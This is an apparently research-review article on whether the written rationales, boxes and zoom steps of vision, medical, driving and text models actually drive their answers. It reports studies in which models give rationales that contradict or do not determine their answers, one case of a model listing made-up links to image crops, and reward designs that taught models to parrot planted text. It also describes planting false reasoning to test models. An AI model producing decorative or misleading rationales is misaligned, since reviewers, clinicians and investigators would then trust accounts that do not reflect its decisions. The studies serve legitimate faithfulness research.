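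One proposed rule is that a model needs a tool at run time when the tool supplies information the model doesn't have. A web search does this, so training can't replace it. A crop usually only makes existing information easier to read, so training can replace much of its benefit. But if software has shrunk a photograph before the model sees it, training can't replace a crop of the original, because only the original contains the lost detail.

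Wei and colleagues' data also provide some evidence on the open question of what DeepEyes gained from training with its tool. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on DeepEyes's questions without any zooming, its accuracy on HR-Bench 4K rose from 78.9% to 84.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B is newer than the model DeepEyes started from, so the older model may not have improved by the same amount, but the questions alone can clearly produce a large improvement.

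### Robots that skip their reasoning

A robot can't move while it is still writing out intermediate steps, which is a practical reason to leave them out. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Some developers train such models to output a plan, the next subtask and boxes around the relevant objects before each movement. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations of why this helps. The reasoning might improve the model's internal representation of the scene, break the task into parts that are easier to learn, or give the model more computation through the extra tokens.

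One study used a separate training method to test each explanation for why reasoning improves performance. Adding meaningless tokens lowered the success rate by 3.8 percentage points on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, so more computation alone didn't help. Showing the model the reasoning during training without teaching it to write it raised success by 2.9 points. Teaching the model to write the reasoning before teaching it to move raised success by 5.4 points. The best of the faster methods randomly left the reasoning out of some training examples, so the model learned to act with or without it. That model succeeded in 89.4% of attempts without writing any reasoning, compared with 90.8% for a model that always wrote its reasoning first.

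The result was different on Bridge, a more varied set of tasks with a real robot. The faster methods still beat a model with no training in reasoning, but writing the reasoning before each movement worked best. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, mistakes that a box or a planned path might have prevented. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks are so uniform that the model can memorise the reasoning for each one.

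These comparisons changed both the training examples and the use of the reasoning, but in *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) kept the examples, instructions and training procedure the same. In both of their main versions, one part of the model learns to write the reasoning and another produces the movements. The versions differ only in whether the second part can read the reasoning written for the current movement. On four benchmarks of robot manipulation and driving, the version that couldn't read the reasoning performed as well as the one that could and responded up to 3.4 times as fast. Both did better than a model that had never learned to write reasoning.

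Lu and colleagues point out that the reasoning comes entirely from what the model has already received, so reading it back adds computation but no information. The same is true of a box written as text. Notes about the past do add information in tasks such as pressing a button a set number of times, because the current camera image doesn't show how many presses have already happened. In these tasks, the model writes down each subtask while the robot is moving and reads the list before later movements. A note therefore can't influence the movement it describes, but the next movement may depend on it.

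### When the box is still on display

If accuracy is the only goal, there is no reason to restore the model's dependence on perception steps. A model that can find the bucket without zooming answers sooner, and a misplaced box can't lead it to a wrong answer.

A reviewer who checks boxes instead of answers can be misled when a model no longer needs to zoom but still does. A model that has stopped zooming leaves the reviewer with nothing to check, but it doesn't create a false impression. Rewarding the zoom step makes unneeded zooming more likely. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, zooming faded under the answer reward, while a bonus for zooming kept it in every rollout and added only 0.7 points of accuracy.

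A developer could also create the problem without any such reward. iVGR answers most accurately in plain text and can draw boxes on request, so a developer might be tempted to take the answer from one run and the box from another. The box would be reasonable, but it would have had no influence on the answer.

The order in which outputs appear can make this clearer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) concludes that for capable robots, written reasoning can be more useful in shaping training, with the explanation coming after the decision at run time. People who see the explanation after the movement are less likely to assume that it guided the movement. A developer could likewise label a box as drawn after the answer. The reviewer still wouldn't have to search the harbour for the bucket, but would have to check its colour.

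## Written rationales in vision models, including medical and driving models

A written rationale, unlike a box drawn on the image, usually ends in a conclusion, so anyone can check whether the model's answer agrees with it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, made this comparison for five open models and also tampered with their reasoning. All five are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. One of them, ViGoRL-Spatial, is the model that Sarch and colleagues trained to attach image coordinates to its reasoning steps.

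### Answering without a rationale

Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by filling in the rationale themselves with "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer," so the model had to answer immediately. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on tests of counting and spatial relations.

| Test | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
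|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | −1.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| CV-Bench | −1.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Spatial-MM, objects | −0.1 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Spatial-MM, several steps | +6.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| WhatsUp | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +2.3 |

ViGoRL-Spatial did better without its reasoning on all five tests, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The largest gain was 16 more correct answers out of about 310, on questions chosen because they need several steps of reasoning. The model also improved on three more general tests, including V* Bench, where it answered four more questions correctly. The paper describes ViGoRL-Spatial as fairly insensitive to whether it reasons, but none of the other models improved as consistently.

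Learning to reason with coordinates may still have helped ViGoRL-Spatial during training, as practice with boxes seems to have helped iVGR. The test also removes the words and coordinates together, so it can't show which lowered accuracy.

A written rationale still affects the model's answers. On 3DSRBench, it made the model more certain of its answers but no more accurate. The entropy of the answers, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.27 to 0.91 when the model couldn't reason.

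### Planting a mistake in the rationale

Zhao and colleagues therefore also planted mistakes, a technique researchers had already used on text-only models. They began the model's rationale with a false statement and let the model continue. For the harbour photograph, the false statement might be that the image shows a green bucket. In a separate test, they put a false caption before the question.

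Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially. The neutral caption "This is an image." made almost no difference, and a correct caption raised accuracy. The models were therefore responding to the content of the text and not just to an unfamiliar prompt.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, then judged whether each rationale's final conclusion matched the answer. Some models often kept the right answer while their rationales continued with the planted mistake. The models that best resisted the mistakes also contradicted themselves most often, even on questions with no planted text. In one such case, the model counted one curtain in its rationale but chose the correct option, two.

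To check the judge, Zhao and colleagues had people label 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, two thirds of them with planted reasoning. The judge agreed with the majority human label in 91.8% of cases. It marked 35% of the responses as inconsistent, while people marked 29%, so the published figures probably overstate inconsistency slightly.

Zhao and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but they stress that it checks only whether the rationale agrees with the answer, not what role the rationale played in the model's decision.

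An answer that contradicts the rationale may be the one the model would have given anyway. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the probability a model originally assigned to the right answer predicted whether that answer would survive a false opening planted in the rationale. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the score was 0.95 for SpaceR, 0.81 for ViGoRL-Spatial and 0.61 for VLAA-Thinker. SpaceR thus tends to keep answers it was already sure of, even when its rationale contradicts them. In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the false openings pushed the probability of the right answer close to zero.

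Depending more on the rationale is therefore not always better. VLAA-Thinker's answers follow its rationale more closely, which makes the rationale more informative but also means that a mistake in it can make the answer wrong. Ideally, a model would correct the mistake in the rationale and then answer from the corrected version, but the models did this only sometimes.

Planted text can also affect the boxes that models draw. In another test, the models had to box an object that matched a description, with a rationale that began by placing the object on the wrong side of the image. Average IoU fell by 80% for SpaceR, 22% for VLAA-Thinker, 19% for Video-R1 and 11% for Vision-R1. But the boxes shifted toward the wrong side in only 33% to 45% of cases, so much of SpaceR's loss probably came from general disruption. Dukre and colleagues' medical study did not include a test of this kind.

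### Closed models

The four closed models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their answers agreed with their rationales much more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a weakness of current open models and their training rather than an unavoidable result of these tasks.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because outsiders can't insert text into a closed model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had to instruct these models to start from the false statement, which is probably a weaker intervention. These models can also reason privately before writing the visible response. The visible rationale may therefore be a tidy account of an answer the model had already reached, and it would then be consistent with that answer whether or not the answer depended on it.

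Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced an unusually literal case of performative grounding. After a false opening, it listed made-up web links to six "crops of this image" that were supposed to help it see better. It then re-examined the scene in words and answered correctly.

### What reinforcement learning does to consistency

To see how inconsistency develops, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. A rollout earned 0.1 for the right format and 1 if its answer was also correct. The smallest of their three training sets contained 32,000 spatial and 15,000 counting questions, and the next added 2,100 geometry problems. The last used the same questions but added text to 40% of the spatial and counting ones. The added text was split equally among true captions, false captions, true openings for the rationale and false openings.

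Accuracy rose with all three sets, but consistency generally fell, even on ordinary questions. This can happen because a correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether or not the rationale supports it. Training with added text made the model much better at resisting false captions and somewhat better at resisting false openings, but didn't stop the decline in consistency.

Results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between the three sets of training data, so any ranking of the sets is uncertain. The decline in consistency is more credible because it appeared with all three.

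In a further experiment, a correct answer earned the full reward only if a language model judged it consistent with the rationale. This kept answers and rationales in agreement, and on ordinary questions it generally raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. However, the trained model became more likely to follow misleading text.

Combining the consistency reward with the added text often made training collapse. In one example, the question was what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and a false caption placed celery sticks there. The collapsed model repeated the caption as its entire rationale and answered "celery sticks". A model trained with the added text but without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

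The incentives help to explain this. An ordinary outcome reward lets the model leave a false statement at the start of its rationale and still answer correctly. The consistency reward does not, so the model must either correct its rationale, which is difficult, or accept the statement. Accepting it earns full reward when the statement is true and none when it is false, and half of the added texts were true. Zhao and colleagues think the model learned this shortcut because it couldn't reliably tell good reasoning from bad.

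The reward had therefore made answers agree with the rationale by making the model rely on whatever text it was given. Consistency rewards don't always have this effect. In Kancheti and colleagues' Faithful GRPO, which also rewarded accurate bounding boxes, consistency and accuracy rose together.

### Medical answers that survive the wrong scan

A medical model's rationale can read like a radiologist's report, so it is especially important to know whether the model used the scan. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one with no medical training, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one trained the same way on medical questions with images. Each version was given 100 questions from each of four medical tests, first with the right image, then with a plain grey one, then with an image from another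 question.

| Version | Right image | Grey image | Wrong image | Answers that changed with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

Training on images and text raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but it also made answers less likely to change when the image was wrong. Accuracy rose more with the wrong image (5 points) than with the right one.

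That increase came almost entirely from PMC-VQA, the collection that also supplied the training questions. On its 100 test questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image and from 25% to 44% with the wrong one. The model had apparently learned which answers tend to be correct in this collection. On the other three tests combined, accuracy with the wrong image barely changed.

The fall from 48.2% to 39.8% somewhat exaggerates the loss of useful dependence on the image, because it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The published rates imply that these changes fell from about 7% to 3% of all questions, which accounts for roughly half of the decline. A model that guesses less will make fewer of them even if it uses the image just as much.

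The results also differ between tests. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, training on images made answers less likely to change when the model was shown the wrong image, but the drop in accuracy with wrong images grew from 9 points to 17. On PathVQA, which uses microscope images, the version trained on text scored 65% with wrong images and 56% with the right ones. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that relevant images disrupted what the model had learned from text, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −21 to +5 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

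Between 68% and 74% of responses made claims about the image that weren't in the question. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer with the wrong image. Zafar and colleagues call this hallucinated visual reasoning, which is too strong. If two scans both show a normal liver, a model that examines them carefully should give the same answer for both. The experiment also changed the image, not the rationale, so it can't show whether the answers depended on what the model wrote.

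### Editing one clinical detail

To test that, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed a single detail in a model's own rationale, such as the side of the body, the size of a lesion or whether a finding was present. They then checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited rationale implied. They tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on VQA-RAD. Their main results cover about 500 questions per model, and these questions have a fixed set of possible answers, mostly yes or no.

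A model might follow edited text because its answer depends on its reasoning, or because it defers to any medical text it receives. To distinguish these explanations, Bhowal and colleagues delivered the same edit in two ways. In one, they presented it as outside evidence with an instruction to trust it. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the answer changed to the value the edit implied.

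| Edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Placed as own reasoning, edits to presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Placed as own reasoning, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording a rationale without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the effect comes from the edited detail. Deference explains part of the effect in MedGemma, where the share of changed answers fell from 55.9% to 46.9% when Bhowal and colleagues removed the instruction to trust the evidence. The instruction made no clear difference in LLaVA-Med.

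They also gave the edited text different labels. LLaVA-Med followed a note from a senior radiologist about as often as one from a medical student. It adopted the implied answer 16.0% of the time when the text was labeled "Your own earlier finding", compared with 73.5% when the same text replaced its own reasoning. Telling a model that it wrote something is therefore a poor substitute for editing its actual reasoning.

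The paper concludes that someone who reads such a rationale "is reading the thing that produced the answer". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because LLaVA-Med's rationales average only 11 words and often amount to the answer itself. One is that the heart's outline appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing that sentence gives the model the answer.

An answer can also depend on a rationale that has little to do with the scan. LLaVA-Med got 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions right, little better than guessing, so its rationales can't have reflected the scans very well. When a grey image replaced the scan, both models followed the edited evidence more often, and the share of MedGemma's answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. The study didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how a reward would affect these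 results.

The results for left and right matter because confusing the two can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body. Edits to the side had little effect in LLaVA-Med and failed about half the time in MedGemma, though these results rest on only 29 and 38 questions, respectively. The side named in the rationale is therefore a poor guide to the side the answer is based on.

### From box to description to diagnosis

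*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined the steps between an image and a diagnosis separately. Doctors marked relevant regions on about 12,000 images from the brain scans of 64 patients, described the abnormalities in those regions and graded their severity. Models then learned from these examples to write boxes marking the regions, a description, a grade and finally a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia. The training was supervised fine-tuning without rewards, so the study shows how the steps relate to each other but not how reinforcement learning affects them.

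The main experiments used ExGra-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, which reached 60.4% accuracy with its own steps. When it received the doctors' boxes as text and wrote the remaining steps itself, accuracy rose to only about 62%. Adding the doctors' descriptions raised it to 99%.

The model's own boxes overlapped poorly with the doctors', with an average IoU of 0.25, so better boxes had plenty of room to help, but they hardly did. This suggests that the diagnosis depends little on written coordinates. Boxes drawn directly on the image were more useful, and a version of the model that used them reached 73%.

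The 99% is less impressive than it might seem, because a correct description almost gives away the diagnosis. The descriptions mention features that doctors use to grade dementia, such as shrinkage of brain tissue. The model clearly uses a good description when it has one, but producing one from the scan is difficult, and the written boxes didn't help much with that.

Boxes made a larger difference during training:

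| Steps in the training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| Description, grade and diagnosis, no boxes | 44.4% |
| All steps, with boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| All steps, with the right boxes | 60.4% |

In Le-Duc and colleagues' tests, adding the right boxes gained 16 points and adding boxes from other images gained 11, although they conclude that accurate boxes are critical. Similarly, Shrestha and colleagues found that training on irrelevant regions worked as well as training on relevant ones. The comparison isn't exact, because brain scans look much alike and a box from another patient may still land near the right structure. The test images come from only nine patients, so the smaller differences could easily be due to which patients were included.

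### Driving plans that bypass the reasoning

Some driving models write a rationale before they output a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Besides camera images, they often receive text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without each kind of information, using about 50,000 examples from real driving. The table shows how closely three-second plans from models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched those of human drivers, scored out of 100.

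| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, text about the car, written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Images, text about the car | 92.6 |
| Text about the car only | 92.9 |
| Images, written reasoning | 54.6 |

The model without images or reasoning did as well as the others. A car's speed and recent path are usually strong predictors of where it will go over the next three seconds, so the model could do well on this test without images of the road.

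Song and colleagues then changed the reasoning itself by replacing the driving decision in the rationale with an incompatible one from another scene. They left the images alone and let the model continue. The score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39, and from 92.38 to 92.17 in a simulation in which the car followed its own plans. These are averages, and the paper doesn't report how far individual plans moved. But a car that followed the substituted decisions should have done much worse, so this is the most direct evidence in this section of a decorative rationale.

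Reinforcement learning didn't help when Song and colleagues applied GRPO on 1,000 further examples, with rewards for the plan's positions and speeds and for using the required format. The format reward encouraged the model to write a rationale but not to follow it. The model scored 92.3 afterwards. They then altered the car's recorded path, changing a drift to the left into a drift to the right, for instance. The planned direction flipped too, but in every response they inspected, the reasoning still supported the original direction.

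The study doesn't include a model that had images but neither reasoning nor text about the car, so it can't show whether the reasoning would matter without the shortcut. The safest conclusion is that these models don't use their reasoning when speed and recent positions are enough to produce a good plan.

### Rewards for agreement between reasoning and driving

Other developers reward such agreement directly. *WorkDrive* and *Alpamayo-R1* show two ways of doing it. In *WorkDrive* (2026), which concerns roadworks, the model names a manoeuvre before it writes the trajectory, and the reward is

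$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{consistency}}$$

A program uses the trajectory's average curvature to determine which way the car turns, then compares this with the manoeuvre the model named. The formula doesn't check whether the manoeuvre is right for the road, so a model that names a left turn and turns left earns the consistency reward even if it should have gone straight on. A model can also earn the reward by, in effect, planning the trajectory first and then naming whatever manoeuvre fits it.

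*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) adds safeguards against this. Its reward also scores the trajectory, and a large language model grades the reasoning against a reference explanation. The grader checks whether the reasoning describes the right driving decision and identifies causes visible in the scene. But like the box rewards, this reward doesn't test whether the trajectory depends on the reasoning.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the rationales from before and after training differed and whether each fitted the scene. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the rationale improved,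 but driving also improved in some cases where the rationale stayed the same or got worse.

This could mean that the plan doesn't depend on the rationale, but training might instead have improved how the model turns the same rationale into a trajectory. Editing the rationale would distinguish the two explanations.

Foutter and colleagues also built a stricter reward using a critic called Pinocchio, which checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification. It also compares the trajectory with both the manoeuvre and the justification. Training with this critic improved their faithfulness score by 4% over training with a reward for reasoning–action agreement, and by 18% over training with a reward for trajectory accuracy alone. The resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive as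 a leading existing model when they edited unusual events, such as a fallen tree blocking the lane, into or out of the scene.

The edited scenes provide better evidence than the faithfulness score because, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a consistent model could still bypass its reasoning. But editing a scene, like masking part of a photograph, shows only that the model reacts to the right things, not that it uses its rationale to do so.

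Their strictest definition of faithfulness would require all information to reach the trajectory through the written reasoning. That seems undesirable in a car, because a sentence such as "yield to the cyclist" doesn't give the cyclist's exact position, and a planner without direct access to the camera images would probably drive worse. It is enough for the plan to change when the sentence changes, even if the planner also uses the images directly.

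Rewarding agreement may also make models worse at answering causal questions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that a later model in the series, Alpamayo-1.5, scored 33.7 points lower on causal questions about driving after reinforcement learning. The paper names the consistency reward as a probable cause. Another model showed no such drop after training that rewarded simulated driving and updated only the part that produces actions. But because the two models differ in both their rewards and the parts updated, the consistency reward's role remains a hypothesis.

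### What a clinician or safety engineer can infer

A rationale that contradicts the answer is a good reason to reject the response or re-examine the case. Agreement is a much weaker reason to trust the response, especially if the model was rewarded for it in training.

A clinician can still use the rationale as a list of claims to check. If it mentions a nodule in the right lung, the clinician can look there. If there is no nodule, the model has made at least one mistake. Finding one confirms the claim but doesn't show that the model based its answer on it. The clinician needs to check the side of the body against the scan separately, because answers often don't follow the side given in the rationale.

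Correcting a model's rationale doesn't reliably correct its answer. When Bhowal and colleagues gave LLaVA-Med edited findings as evidence, its answer changed to match them only a third of the time. A clinician who pastes a corrected finding into the conversation therefore has to read the new answer to see whether it reflects the correction.

An automatic check can stop a car from carrying out a different manoeuvre from the one it announced. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), some systems already flag or reject such mismatches while driving, but guarantees still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. Such a check would miss a plan that the model extrapolated from the car's speed and recent path if the model gave a plausible explanation for it.

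The same caution applies after an accident. The sentence "braking for the pedestrian" in the log doesn't establish why the car braked. Investigators could replay the recording with the pedestrian removed to see whether the pedestrian affected the braking. They could then restore the pedestrian and edit only the sentence to see whether the rationale affected it.

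## Step rewards and faithful reasoning in text-only models

Researchers compared rewards for steps with rewards for answers in mathematics well before vision models began to crop images. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. Training on final answers and training on worked solutions led to similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3% in one comparison. The difference was much larger when people checked the steps in solutions with the right answer. They found a wrong step in 12.4% of these solutions when the model was trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8% when it was trained on worked solutions and feedback on single steps.

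In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgments of single steps in solutions to harder problems. They used these to train a reward model at OpenAI, then had it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The solution it picked had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, a higher share than with a reward model trained on outcomes. Neither study measured whether the answers depended on the steps. Uesato and colleagues measured whether steps were valid and answers correct, and Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. A model that already had the answer 31 could write "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 5 = 31" without using them, and still do well on both measures. Step feedback only checks that a model writes reasoning that people endorse, although Lightman and colleagues say it rewards models for "following"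 such reasoning.

### What outcome training does to faithfulness

Later studies did test how rationales relate to answers, often by adding a hint to the question, such as a professor's guess that the answer is 33, and checking whether a model that adopts the hinted answer mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that the rate at which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint was often below 20%. Under outcome rewards, this rate rose early in training and then levelled off. A rationale that doesn't mention the hint leaves out something the answer depended on, but the answer may still have depended on what the rationale did contain.

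*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this second kind of dependence by inserting a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's own reasoning and letting the model continue. Its 7,186 questions cover mathematics, code, law and four other areas. It scored only cases in which the inserted argument contradicted the model's usual conclusion.

Suppose the model normally answers 31 and the planted text argues for 33. Han and colleagues count the model as faithful if its reasoning and answer agree in both runs, and if the planted text changes either the conclusion of the later reasoning or the answer. A model that departs from the planted argument still counts as consistent if it points out the mistake. About half of responses from twelve open models failed the test. Scores were lowest for code and mathematics, at 24% and 28%, and highest for legal questions, at 70%.

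To see how training affects the score, they compared different versions of two model families:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards depend on the format and the final answer, but not on whether the two parts of a response fit together. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the score, though. MiMo-7B scored almost the same after reinforcement learning alone as it did before any of this training.

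The score also penalises some good behaviour. If a model openly rejects the planted argument and returns to 31, neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so it fails the third condition. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower the score by making a model better at catching mistakes. Across the twelve models, however, most failures occurred because the model contradicted the planted text or its own later reasoning without explaining why, for example by arguing for 33 and then answering 31. This makes the drop more worrying, but it is better evidence of a loss of consistency than of a loss of dependence.

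Han and colleagues also examined the reasoning-step reward from Open-R1, a public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. They applied it to finished responses from four models and found an average reward of 0.63 when the answer was consistent with the steps and 0.67 when it was not. Training on this reward would therefore not clearly encourage a model to make its answer agree with its steps. More generally, *VeriGate* points out that rewarding a rationale based on a grader's score can make the rationale less informative, because a model can exploit a learned grader's systematic mistakes without reasoning any better.

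Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of removals changed the answer on five of six tests. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of removals changed the answer on the two tests reported in most detail. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

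Their comparison is weaker than the one in *RFEval*, because it mostly compares different models instead of following one model through training. The figures for o4-mini are also hard to believe. In one test, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When o4-mini saw only one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, although guessing would repeat it about half the time. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers. It seems more likely that many of the altered prompts produced no usable answer and the program counted these cases as changes.

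### Easy questions and hard questions

A model's answers can depend on its rationale for some questions but not others. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) looked for a pattern in when this happens. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

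In the egg problem, they might change the first step to "3 × 12 = 38". The model could continue with 36 without mentioning the error, point out the mistake and correct it, or subtract five from 38 and answer 33. The table shows how often the planted error led to a wrong answer. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has difficult reasoning puzzles.

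| Model | Result | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Normal accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Wrong after planted error | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Normal accuracy | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong after planted error | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Normal accuracy | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Wrong after planted error | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

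Gemma and Llama followed planted errors more often on the tests that were harder for them. Llama, the less accurate of the two, followed them more often than Gemma did on every test. This fits the idea that a model uses its written steps mainly when it can't reach the answer without them.

However, the three tests also used different types of error. In the table, the GSM8K errors were changed numbers or operations, while the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also planted false statements in GSM8K solutions, and 6.5% led Gemma to a wrong answer. In the hard arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of planted numerical errors did so, compared with 18.6% of false statements, so the type of error matters a great deal there. Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains. But they measure difficulty mostly by which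 test a question came from, so the figure could also reflect other differences between the tests.

The comparison across 29 MMLU subjects is more convincing because the subjects share a question format and the same kinds of planted error. Gemma followed the errors more often in subjects that were harder for it. The rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

Human annotation suggests that the rate for BIG-Bench Hard is too high. In a random sample, annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same. The automatic labels were much less reliable for distinguishing ignored errors from corrected ones. The share of continuations avoiding the error that were labeled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%,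 depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the judge model.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B doesn't fit the pattern well, since it rarely followed errors even on tests that were hard for it. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its own work, gained through reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on text from the larger R1, so this one would have learned the habit by imitation. The errors also came in the steps that this model writes after a separate thinking section, so it could have taken the right answer from that section if it was still available.

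Jia and Mu also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from Gemma's internal activations what it would do with the planted error. The best probe was 86.2% accurate at predicting whether the model would follow the error. A probe for whether it would ignore the error reached 79.4%, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Both accuracies were measured against the automatic labels. On nearly 200 cases labelled by a person, the probe for ignoring the error was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing that the model ignored it.

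Jia and Mu had little success changing the behaviour through the model's activations. They took the direction that a probe associated with following errors and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. This never changed the outcome in 726 attempts on cases where the model had ignored the error. Using eight directions at once at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. A probe might help to identify answers that don't depend on the rationale, but these interventions didn't reliably make answers depend on it.

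### Blocking the direct route

If a model can answer straight from the question, another approach is to make that route harder to learn. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a response as a prompt *P*, a rationale *C* and an answer *A*. In their account, a faithful response sends the information that determines the answer from *P* to *C* and then to *A*, without a direct route from *P* to *A*. They break this down into three conditions:

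$$H(A \mid C)\ \text{is low}, \qquad I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad A\ \text{depends causally on}\ C$$

The first condition, sufficiency, means that someone who read only the rationale could predict the answer, so the entropy *H*, or uncertainty, is low. "36 − 5 = 31" meets this condition, but "I will work through this carefully" does not. The second, completeness, means that the prompt adds no information about the answer once we know the rationale. A model that copies a hint without mentioning it fails this condition. The third, necessity, is another name for dependence.

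Testing these conditions directly for every response would be slow, so Jia and colleagues use approximations. For sufficiency, they measure how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when it sees only the rationale. For the other two, they calculate how strongly the answer's probability responds to a tiny change in the internal representation of each token *t*. If *g*ₜ is the size of that response, the shares belonging to the prompt and the rationale are

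$$D = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad N = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

A high *D* suggests a strong direct route from the prompt to the answer, and a high *N* suggests that the answer depends on the rationale. Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. One model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its cases and the other in 54.3%, and all three measures ranked the first as more faithful. With only two models, however, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time. Another measure, which compares the answer's probabilities with and without the rationale, ranked them in the wrong order.

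Their training methods leave the rollouts and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged. They only alter how the program updates the model afterwards:

- The update mask prevents the answer tokens from reading the prompt while the program computes the update.
- The gradient mask lets them read it, but prevents training from strengthening that connection.
- The rationale-only gradient allows only the positions of the rationale's tokens to contribute to changes in the model's weights.
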